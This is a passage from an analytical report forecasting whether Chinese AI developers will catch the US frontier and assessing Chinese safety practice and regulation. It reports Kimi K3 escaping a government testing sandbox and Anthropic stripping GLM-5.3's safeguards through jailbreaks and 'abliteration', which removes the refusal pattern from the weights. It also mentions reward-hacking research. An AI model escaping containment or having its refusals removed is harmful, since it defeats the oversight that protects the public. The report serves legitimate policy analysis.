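Sentinel, a team of forecasters, gave a 73 per cent chance (range 65 to 80) that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI, scaling01's figure for Fable 5, by March 2027. In April, its forecasters' average estimate for the arrival of an open-weight model at the level of Mythos had been 15 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. According to a reply to a reader on Sentinel's site, Chinese models would get there by default if trends continued, but a physical shortage of chips could stop them. Both forecasts came before the November rule on rented computing power, which made that shortage more likely.

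Even if Sentinel is right, a Chinese model that scored 160 in March 2027 would fall short of parity. It would roughly match Fable 5 nine months after that model's release on 9 June 2026, and by then the frontier, rising 14 points a year, would be at about 170.

In prediction markets, people buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so the price is a rough probability of that event. On 20 May 2026, Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* stood at 8 per cent, though traders had put only a few thousand dollars into it.

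A similar market on the exchange Kalshi had attracted $8.7 million by 14 August, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). A month after the launch of Kimi K3, traders there gave Anthropic a 66 per cent chance, OpenAI 14.5 per cent and xAI 9.4 per cent. That left about 10 per cent for all other companies, including Google, so the combined chance for Chinese companies must have been below that.

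Both markets pay out based on the ranking at Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A Chinese model could top this ranking by being pleasant to use while still trailing in mathematics or cyber capability. Traders thought even a first-place ranking was unlikely by the end of the year.

One forecast that a Chinese lab would take first place has officially come true, but only on a loose reading. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) predicted that "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard" within a year. In July 2026, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said the prediction required a Chinese model to come first on a broad ranking such as Arena's or the Artificial Analysis index, not just in a narrow subtask. By then, Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena's overall ranking but had not taken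 first place.

Three months later Benaich counted the prediction as correct because a Chinese lab had topped "a major task leaderboard". Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding would fit that description but would not pass the July test. The same report describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By State of AI's own count, 38 per cent of its geopolitical forecasts from 2018 to 2024 came true, compared with 53 per cent of its forecasts on all subjects.

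Definitions mattered just as much in Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024). Forecasters put the probability at 81 per cent, and the question resolved as yes in February 2024, five weeks after it opened. By Epoch's measure, the lag of Chinese models was then nearing its maximum of fourteen months. The question's definition of "frontier" must have included many models well short of the best.

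### What it would take to close the gap

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From this, the Institute for Progress estimates that the Americans should be about 13 months ahead. It also estimates that distillation has recovered about half of this for China, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the calculation and concedes that the evidence for the distillation estimate, which includes DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, is scarce.

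If a 16-fold difference in computing power produces a 13-month lag, the computation needed for a given ability falls about 13-fold a year, which is within the range of estimates for catch-up progress. At that rate, China gains a little over three months each time it doubles its computing power relative to the United States, so two doublings would close a gap of six and a half months. China would probably need more than that, because a follower gets less help from the leader as it catches up.

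#### Enough domestic chips

Chinese chipmakers would therefore have to raise the country's computing power at least fourfold relative to America's. On the Council on Foreign Relations' assumptions, Huawei's output is falling relative to Nvidia's. Harvard Kennedy School notes that domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese AI chip market rose from under 10 per cent to nearly 50 per cent in three years. But that share can rise because Nvidia sells less in China, so it does not measure the country's total computing power.

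The Next Web reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on a cluster of about 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, with no Nvidia hardware at any stage. If this is true, Huawei's systems can already handle the full training of a model with 744 billion parameters. But it would be rash to base a forecast on this claim. The article doesn't specify what ran on which chips, and a cluster of that size would have taken half of Huawei's reported 910B production for 2024. Five months later, Chan and Triolo, who follow the subject closely, still described fully domestic training as yet to be proved.

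In November 2024, 22 forecasters answering Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained by a Chinese firm* put the chance that one such model will have used mainly Chinese chips before 2027 at 54 per cent. That forecast seems to have risen close to 85 per cent by September 2025, because a second question, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025), was by then about whether it would pass that level.

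Training a good model on domestic chips is easier than getting enough of them to catch up with the frontier. Catching up would require Chinese manufacturers to solve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's systems to run for months without serious faults, and total output to grow faster than Nvidia's. Success with domestic chips is more likely to keep Chinese developers from falling further behind than to help them catch up.

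#### A new method found in China

A discovery could substitute for more chips. By the same arithmetic, a method that needed only a quarter of the computation to reach a given ability would close the gap, provided that American developers did not have it. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold efficiency gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, which by itself would narrow the gap by about four months, but the gain took a year, and American methods also improved during that year.

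China has the researchers it needs. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, and a growing number stay to work, according to 80,000 Hours. It is less clear whether Chinese developers can run enough experiments. According to ChinaTalk, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, there is little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better methods faster than developers with many, who can test more ideas. A chip shortage may lead researchers to look for ways of saving compute that companies with more chips neglect. That would explain why so many Chinese advances concern efficiency, but it would not make Chinese advances larger overall.

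The developer would also have to keep the method secret. Publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, reveals a new architecture, and keeping the model closed protects it better. A new recipe for training data is easier to hide because nobody can work it out from the weights.

Trend lines would give no warning of such a discovery. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that neither the two governments nor the companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so the real state of the competition seldom becomes clear until an event exposes it. Its example is DeepSeek R1, which showed that the gap was much narrower than people had assumed. But R1 only brought DeepSeek closer to the frontier, and a discovery that produced a lead would have to be much bigger.

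#### Stolen weights

A developer that obtained the weights of the best American model would reach parity that day, and it might get a model that the American company had not released. The accusations against Chinese developers so far concern the outputs of American models, not their weights. Stealing weights requires copying a very large set of files from a company's internal systems undetected, whereas anyone with a paid account can collect outputs.

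The thief would also need hardware to run the model. Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, according to scaling01. At one byte each, they would fill 10,000 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need about 70 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. A large Chinese company could run some copies, but not as many as Anthropic does.

A stolen model would also fall behind as the frontier advances. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year and the thief cannot improve the model, the thief will be 7 points behind again after six months. In practice the thief could do better by training the model further and distilling it without limits, using the full reasoning that American companies now hide. Staying level would still require either research as fast as the leader's or another theft, so theft leads to parity much more easily than to a lead.

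#### An American pause

If American developers stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would close the gap without any breakthrough. If they kept gaining 14 points a year, they would close a 7-point gap in six months. This assumes that their progress does not depend on American developers, and other assumptions give quite different results.

| Leader's gain per year | Follower's gain per year | Time to close a 7-point gap |
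|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 points | 6 months |
| 0 points | 7 points | 12 months |
| 7 points | 14 points | 12 months |
| 7 points | 7 points | Never |

The Institute for Progress' figures allow a similar estimate. A Chinese developer that had to do everything itself would need about 13 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. But existing American models would stay on sale during a pause in training, so the Chinese developer could keep learning from them until it caught up. If the Americans stopped training completely, catching up therefore seems likely to take closer to six months than 13. The unreleased models that American companies already have would add about two months, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

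Most proposals would stop far short of that. ChinaTalk considers limits on American developers, such as caps on their computing power or on the automation of their research, and concludes that these would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Ability rises by a similar amount each time computing power doubles, so a large cut does less than proportionate damage. Halving American companies' computing power would set them back a little over three months, by the conversion used above. The lead would probably survive a single cut, but a government that kept tightening the limits while China kept building would eventually eliminate it.

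ChinaTalk's other case is a rule that makes companies hold finished models back for longer safety tests. If Chinese developers gain six months by learning from American models, and each American model comes out six months later, the delay also deprives them of about six months of new models to learn from. Public rankings would at first show the gap shrinking, perhaps to almost nothing, while the real gap stayed much the same, so released models would be a badly misleading measure of parity.

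The argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American developers. If distillation and other ways of following save Chinese developers two months rather than six, withholding American models would barely slow China and would leave American customers with older models. It would still not slow research inside the American companies.

#### AI that does AI research

AI systems have begun to do part of the work of building their successors, which could widen or narrow the gap. Benaich reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still chose the tasks and supervised the work, and nobody has yet shown a system that keeps improving itself without them.

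A constant delay produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If one country's best model stays six months behind the other's, it trails by 7.5 points when the frontier rises by 15 points a year. If automation doubles that pace to 30 points a year, the same delay produces a 15-point gap. Estimates of the gap in months would not show this increase.

Such a change can happen even if the leader's advantage is not self-reinforcing. Suppose a developer's pace doubles when its models reach a certain level, and the follower reaches that level six months after the leader. During those six months the leader gains 15 points and the follower 7.5, so the gap grows from 7.5 points to 15. Once the follower speeds up too, the gap stays at 15.

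An advantage compounds only if the follower gets less from automation than the leader did at the same level. If the follower's pace in this example rose to 22.5 points a year instead of 30, the gap would widen by 7.5 points a year. After one year, the gap would be 22.5 points, and the lag would have grown from six months to nine.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller gain in China. A company with 16 times the chips can run many more copies of its model as researchers and can run the experiments they propose. It also has more money to expand. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese estimate that China will spend about $220 billion on AI in 2026, against $840 billion in the United States. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

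The leader can also keep its best model for its own research. Followers could then not distil or rent it, and they would lose the advantage that has kept them close. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, relies on this mechanism to describe how a lead might compound, though it is not evidence that one will. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research, to outpace its American competitors and a Chinese rival called DeepCent.

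Other considerations point to a weaker effect. If experiments limit the pace of research, extra AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips, in America as well as in China. Ideas also leak, and a follower can adopt a result without repeating the failed attempts behind it. Chinese models are already strong at some AI research work, too. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast programs for AI chips, which scaling01 notes researchers need to test each new design quickly and cheaply.

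Epoch AI finds that the whole frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, without accelerating, while AI took over a growing part of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's trend line is steeper with Mythos Preview than without it, but one model with an estimated score is weak evidence that progress is compounding. Automating research seems more likely to widen the gap than to close it, because it turns an advantage in chips into an advantage in research. It would favour a Chinese developer only if that developer reached the stage of rapid automation first, which could happen if the Americans paused before that stage and China did not.

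### Which position is most likely

In 2027, the best Chinese developer will most likely be some months behind the frontier, and quite possibly further behind than in mid-2026. The ECI trend, the delayed flagships and the new limits on rented chips all suggest this. Even if the boldest-sounding forecasts, such as Tang's and Sentinel's, came true, Chinese developers would still be some months behind.

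Parity is much less likely, but a brief or apparent parity is easy to imagine because ECI scores have wide margins of error. In July, the top of Kimi K3's 90 per cent interval (158.2) just overlapped the bottom of Fable 5's (158), although the central estimates were more than four points apart. A strong Chinese release at the end of a lull in American releases could produce a statistical tie until the next American model came out. Lasting parity would require one of the breaks described above.

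A Chinese lead is the least likely of the three outcomes. The developer would have to be ahead of every American company at the same time, with no better model to learn from and fewer chips for the reinforcement learning that could improve its own model further. Confirming the lead would also require accounting for models that American companies had not released.

This order depends most heavily on the assumption that the leading American developers keep advancing. A pause would require only a decision, while the other breaks in the trend would require something difficult, such as a fourfold relative increase in computing power or a discovery that stays secret. Benaich recounts that by late 2026 the heads of some American developers were asking for a way to slow their industry, though they disagreed about outside evaluation and about how much each company should decide for itself. A short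 or partial slowdown would probably leave the order unchanged. If American developers stopped completely for a year while China continued, parity would become more likely than not.

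## Safety practice now and whether it would improve before parity

No Chinese company that outside experts have graded has published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capability levels to required tests and safeguards. Several developers did change their practice in the second half of 2026, within weeks or months of their models becoming much better at hacking, but the changes were narrow. A Chinese developer that reached parity within a year would probably handle its model much as it handles models now, though its practice could change a great deal if parity took until 2030.

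### What the developers do and what they publish

A safety framework sets conditions in advance for releasing a model. For example, it might require a company to screen every request and guard the weights more closely before releasing a model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had frameworks, after the number more than doubled in 2025.

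The most detailed comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud division each received a D-, and DeepSeek received an F. The institute did not rate Moonshot, ByteDance or Xiaomi.

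| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Z.ai | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | None published | None published | None published | Not rated |
| Own tests for dangerous behaviour | Says it attacks its own models to find faults | Discloses some results on misaligned behaviour | Published cyber results for GLM-5.3 | Says it reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Tests by outsiders | US and UK governments, after launch | Public safety benchmarks, after launch | US and UK governments and Anthropic, after launch | US and UK governments, after launch |
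| Protection of weights | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Release of the latest main model | Open | Closed | Open, after a safety check | Open |

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework or its weights, but its internal testing and security are much harder to see. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and it tries to fill the gaps with a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and neither did xAI or the French developer Mistral. Z.ai did answer, so its low grades rest on better evidence than Alibaba's and DeepSeek's.

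According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own models) throughout development and uses safety data in training. These descriptions are general and include no results or thresholds for an outsider to check, but they are a reason not to treat DeepSeek's F as proof that it does no testing.

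Z.ai tests its models for cyber capability. The German site KIberblick (2026) reproduces figures from the company's model card for GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, a set of Chrome vulnerabilities that the British and American institutes also use, GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The two institutes had also measured 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The index gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, but its evidence cutoff came before Z.ai published these figures.

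Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, so security is unknown for almost every developer, including American ones. A developer that plans to publish its weights within weeks has little reason to build strong protection, so it would lack that protection if it later trained a model too dangerous to publish. Alibaba already has this problem with Qwen4-Max, which is closed.

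The government tests took place after the models were available to the public, so they can be used to warn users and defenders but not to stop a release. In the United States and Britain, the leading companies also let outsiders test some models before launch, and the index credits OpenAI in particular for this.

### The trend in the ratings

The institute published the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, in December 2025. Between the two editions, Z.ai and Alibaba improved in the current harms field, which covers how models behave on safety tests, while DeepSeek got worse. All three became less open in explaining themselves.

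| Winter 2025 to summer 2026 | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D to D- | D- to D- | D to F |
| Current harms | D to C- | D+ to C- | D+ to D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- to D- | F to D- | F to F |
| Existential safety | F to F | F to F | F to F |
| Governance and accountability | D to F | D+ to D- | D to F |
| Information sharing | C- to D | D+ to D | C- to D- |

Small changes in these grades mean little, because each grade is an average of a few experts' opinions, one expert was new to the panel, and the institute had added two indicators to the "current harms" field. But harsher marking does not explain the whole decline, since Google DeepMind and Meta both rose in information sharing while all three Chinese companies fell.

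The only sign of progress on safety frameworks is Alibaba's rise from F to D-, and Alibaba still has not published one. A company can improve quickly, as Meta did when it published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth place to fourth in half a year.

Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, monitors models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its monitoring platform began in 2025 with 15 leading developers from around the world, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The group's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August, the group reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These findings suggest that capability was growing faster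 than safeguards, but they concern the industry as a whole and do not show that Chinese developers did worse than others.

### Whether the ratings exaggerate the gap

Some evidence suggests that Chinese and American safety practices differ less than the grades imply. The American companies publish more because their investors, critics and state legislatures expect it, and this raises their scores on an index built on public documents. Chinese companies work under state rules, which Mint contrasts with the voluntary commitments common in the United States. In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

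The index gives this view some support. xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral came last. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba were only slightly behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta.

The accident record doesn't favor the Americans either. In August 2026, Kimi K3 broke out of a British government testing environment that Frontier Security, an American company, was using. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 did not try to attack anyone else's systems, whereas American models had recently broken into outside institutions' systems.

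But the institute had anticipated the objection about state rules. It gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation in each field, and the panel included Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts concluded that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected the rules the companies work under and little initiative of the companies' own. The low marks therefore already include credit for Chinese law. The panel considered deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

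Other evidence does not depend on disclosure. A major Chinese think tank with state ties tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to issue 24 of *AI Safety in China*. Frontier Security's founder said that Kimi K3 had no such guardrails, though his company sells security and benefits from warnings like this.

Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* claims that Chinese companies have "much worse" safety practices than American ones. This is broadly right about planning and testing for catastrophic risk when the comparison is with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is wrong about xAI, and there isn't enough evidence to support it on ordinary harms or the security of weights. The three strongest companies are the right comparison for the question of parity, because a Chinese developer would be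 reaching the position they now hold.

### What Chinese rules require and leave out

#### Content rules

China regulates what a chatbot says more strictly than what it can do. A company must register a public chatbot with the authorities and test it before launch. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes the standard that took effect in November 2025. At least 96 per cent of the training material must count as safe, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test prompts meant to provoke forbidden answers. Forbidden content includes subversion of the state, violence, discrimination and the unlawful use of people's images. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write the standard.

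A 95 per cent refusal rate would be a weak defence against somebody who wants instructions for a weapon. If each reworded request had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, a person who tried 20 times would get at least one answer about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If the model's weights are open, the person can train it to stop refusing.

Because of the content rules, every large Chinese developer already has people, software and procedures for testing a model before launch, and a regulator that expects to see the results. The state could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks to this process. Adding tests of what an agent does over several hours would be harder, because these need different equipment and skills.

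#### Frameworks and laws

China addresses catastrophic risk most directly in non-binding guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published it in September 2025. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework covers the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the risks of open-source models, and gives other regulators a scheme for grading risks. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. Sheehan and Singer think the framework could preview technical standards and perhaps regulation.

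The warnings about loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework have become stronger with each version. The 2024 edition warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The regulator's standards committee issued version 3.0 in September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses these yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing into new binding law.

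China's amended Cybersecurity Law is also its first national law to mention AI. The new article commits the state to supporting research and improving risk monitoring. According to issue 23 of *AI Safety in China*, the article creates no new duties for developers. The companies' own commitments, described in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), are voluntary.

The 2026 rules come closer to addressing dangerous capabilities. In May, three Chinese authorities issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without supervision. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and directs developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard reports that the government has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Tse believes would be the first in the world.

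#### The draft export controls

On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the ban would cover AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from sandboxes or copying itself. This would tie a legal limit directly to dangerous abilities, but only for exports. A developer could still train such a model and sell access to it inside China.

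Less dangerous frontier models would need an export licence. Colville lists three alternative criteria: at least 2 trillion parameters, at least 10^26 operations of training, or a place in the top ten of a leaderboard. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower test, covering models trained on "important data" that are also very large or highly ranked. Kimi K3 and Qwen4-Max are above the size threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took about a twenty-fourth of 10^26 operations, so Chinese models would meet the size and ranking criteria well before the computation one.

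The ministries allowed a month for comments on the list but required exporters to register affected transfers immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this and suggests that Beijing may want data before it decides what to license. It is unclear how far the rules would limit open weights. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would grant automatic licences for open-source exports. Read literally, the exemption could encourage developers to publish a model before anyone has classified it.

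These rules still leave large gaps. They do not require developers to test before release whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and they set no level of danger at which training must stop. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

### What could raise standards

#### Dangerous capabilities and closed models

A developer may become more careful because its own models have become more dangerous. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It published the weights on 28 August. A Concordia AI researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

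The two weeks of work seem to have achieved little against a determined attacker. Z.ai screens risky requests, monitors what the model does and trains it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training still applies when someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. Z.ai's licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), but a criminal will ignore it.

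Anthropic later tested the published model. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards. The researchers also used "abliteration", which identifies the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request and removes it from the weights. The altered model refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open weights, but others can repeat its tests of GLM-5.3 because the weights are public.

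Moonshot took a different approach in October, announcing that it had reduced the offensive cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company still planned to publish the weights. Removing an ability suits an open model better than training the model to refuse, because it leaves less for a user to unlock. Only tests on the published weights can show how well this works, which depends on whether Moonshot removed the skill or only hid it, and on how much further training would restore it.

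Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted in July that Chinese models would reach a dangerous level within about six months. It expected China to stop publishing its best weights at that point, because strong open hacking tools would threaten China as well. Lawfare expects neither government to tolerate such models for long. If Anthropic's tests are right, GLM-5.3 had reached that level in one kind of exploit within weeks of the prediction, and Z.ai published it anyway. Even so, the October draft suggests the government was moving in the direction Transformer expected. Z.ai's decision to hold GLM-5.4 for a further safety check also suggests the August delay was not a one-off.

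Closing the weights would do more for safety than any of these steps, because the developer would keep control of the model after launch. Alibaba has closed its flagship, apparently to sell subscriptions. A company that closes a model for money can do more to control misuse, but it won't necessarily do so. Closing the model may still make good practice easier to adopt later, since Alibaba could start screening for dangerous requests without changing its business.

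#### State regulation

The Chinese state can raise standards across the industry at once, and it has political reasons to try. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. In September, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator warned about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. The Commerce Ministry gave human control as one reason for the draft export rules.

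It is less certain that the leadership means the same thing as safety researchers do. DigiChina's contributors think Xi may be worried about unpredictable behaviour, but they find no clear sign that he is concerned about AI pursuing its own aims. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that tested coding models, ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term. Its safety benchmark includes power-seeking, but the May 2025 update reported only how often models invent facts, according to ChinAI.

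Responsibility is also divided. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planner, the security services and the army among the bodies involved. The United States has a similar problem. More promisingly, Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads the group writing China's technical standards for AI safety. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes the laboratory as one of the Chinese organisations most concerned with safety.

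#### Investors and foreign customers

Listed companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and large customers may ask for test results before they buy. Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong and sells its models abroad through Amazon's cloud service, fits this theory because it was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. Alibaba does not fit, because it has been public for far longer and has foreign customers but did not respond.

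Moonshot and DeepSeek also plan to list their shares, which may make more information public in 2027. Nobody has yet shown that investors or buyers ask about biological weapons or loss of control. They are more likely to ask about leaked data, reliability and the risk of American sanctions. Pressure from investors and buyers should therefore improve disclosure sooner than it improves tests for catastrophic risk.

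#### Copying published methods

A follower can copy safety methods as it copies training methods. American companies have published their frameworks, many of their tests and much of their safety research, and Concordia AI offers Chinese developers an independent set of measurements. Writing a first framework from these materials should take months at most. The number of companies with a framework has grown rapidly, which supports this estimate. The result may be poor, since the experts behind the index also criticise established frameworks for vague thresholds and weak audits.

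Some of the methods, such as Anthropic's classifiers and account bans, are useless to a developer of open models because they require control over the service. Such a developer can copy other methods, including testing for dangerous abilities, removing dangerous training data, delaying release and researching the model's own behaviour. According to a Concordia AI briefing of October 2026, DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing its task.

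#### Incidents

Chinese authorities have responded quickly to accidents and public alarms. When officials became worried about OpenClaw, an AI agent that many people had installed on their computers, the national computer emergency centre issued a warning. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using OpenClaw safely. The centre then wrote separate advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and the standards committee drafted a practice guide, according to issue 26 of *AI Safety in China*.

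Companies also respond to embarrassing safety failures. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. Such responses tend to fix the fault that caused the embarrassment, but are less likely to lead a company to search for dangers that have not yet appeared, which a developer at the frontier would have to do.

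### What keeps standards low

#### Scarce computing power and price competition

Safety testing and screening use the same chips as training and serving customers. Thorough tests have a model make long attempts at hard tasks many times over, and screening runs a second model alongside the first. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could offer 16,000. With only 8 per cent of the chips he wanted, he would have strong reasons to use them all for training. November's rental limits will have made the shortage worse for some of DeepSeek's rivals.

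Price competition adds to this pressure, because customers notice a lower price more easily than a missing test. But it may be a weaker constraint than the very low prices suggest. Deutsche Bank estimated that the gross margin on selling access to models is as high as 80 per cent, according to UDN. If that is roughly right, the larger companies can pay for safety staff, and the shortage of chips is the more serious obstacle.

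#### Small teams and fast releases

It is unclear how many people work on catastrophic risk at Chinese developers. The institute reports that Alibaba has safety staff in both its model team and its wider security department. ByteDance has far more money than the start-ups, but Concordia AI reports that it set up a new safety department only in autumn 2026. The institute found no clear governance structure at Z.ai, so it is unclear who there could stop a release the business side wanted.

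Fast release leaves little time for safety testing. Mowshowitz argues that DeepSeek looked closer to the frontier in early 2025 partly because it shipped R1 as soon as it was usable, with little concern for such testing. Nathan Lambert guesses that Z.ai also releases models within days of finishing them. If a Chinese developer tested its models for months, as is common at the American companies, it would appear to fall further behind, and investors might punish it.

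#### Reliance on open release

ChinaTalk points out that open weights have brought Chinese companies trust, users and influence that they could not have bought. The state benefits too. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says that open models support China's chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. The paper predicts that Beijing will grade models by risk and restrict only the most dangerous. Concordia AI also reads the October draft as stopping short of ending open weights.

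*Red Lines* (2026), a critical American assessment, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable models. If six of them withheld a dangerous model and the seventh published a similar one, anyone could still download a model with the same dangerous ability. Voluntary caution by Z.ai or Moonshot therefore does much less good without a rule that binds all the developers. Careful companies have a reason to welcome such a rule, because it would also restrain their competitors.

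### Whether there is time before parity

Anthropic's history is one measure of how long serious safeguards take. The company published its first framework in September 2023 and activated stronger protections against the theft of weights and the misuse of models for weapons 20 months later, in May 2025. At the same pace, a Chinese developer that published its first framework in December 2026 would activate similar protections in August 2028. The table compares this timeline with the routes to parity discussed earlier.

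| Route to parity | Time from December 2026 | Are 20 months available? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Immediate if a theft succeeds | No |
| Moonshot's own curve on the Artificial Analysis index | About 2 months | No |
| A complete American halt, starting now | 6 to 13 months | No |
| Best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index | About a year | No |
| Z.ai against OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About three years | Yes |
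| Z.ai against Anthropic on the same index | Never, on current trends | Yes |

The two Artificial Analysis dates come from July, and the gap has not narrowed since, so they are probably too early. The slower routes fit the evidence better. Chinese developers will most likely still be some months behind at the end of 2027, which would leave time for safety practice to improve. But most of the events that could bring parity suddenly would leave almost no time for that.

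Twenty months may overstate the time a Chinese company would need. Anthropic had to invent much of what it did, while a follower can start from the published results. Anthropic also spent part of the period waiting for a model dangerous enough to require the stronger protections. However, an open developer would need extra time to change how it releases its models, since Anthropic already controlled access to its own. No Chinese developer is known to have taken the first step, so the whole process still lies ahead.

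Chinese companies have moved much faster on single problems than the state has on policy. Z.ai took two weeks to add protections to GLM-5.3, and Moonshot announced a model with less hacking ability 100 days after Kimi K3. The state took 20 months to go from the first official warning about loss of control, in September 2024, to the agent policy of May 2026, and the mandatory standard was still being drafted in September 2026.

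At these speeds, cyber tests before release will probably be routine among Chinese developers by the end of 2027, and at least one company is likely to have published a safety framework. Closed or delayed flagship models will probably be more common, especially if the export controls take effect in roughly their draft form. Tests for biological weapons that outside experts can check are less likely, because Chinese regulators have not required them and they need specialist staff. Strong protection of weights and serious tests for loss of control look least likely, since neither helps to sell a model and both use scarce chips or engineers.

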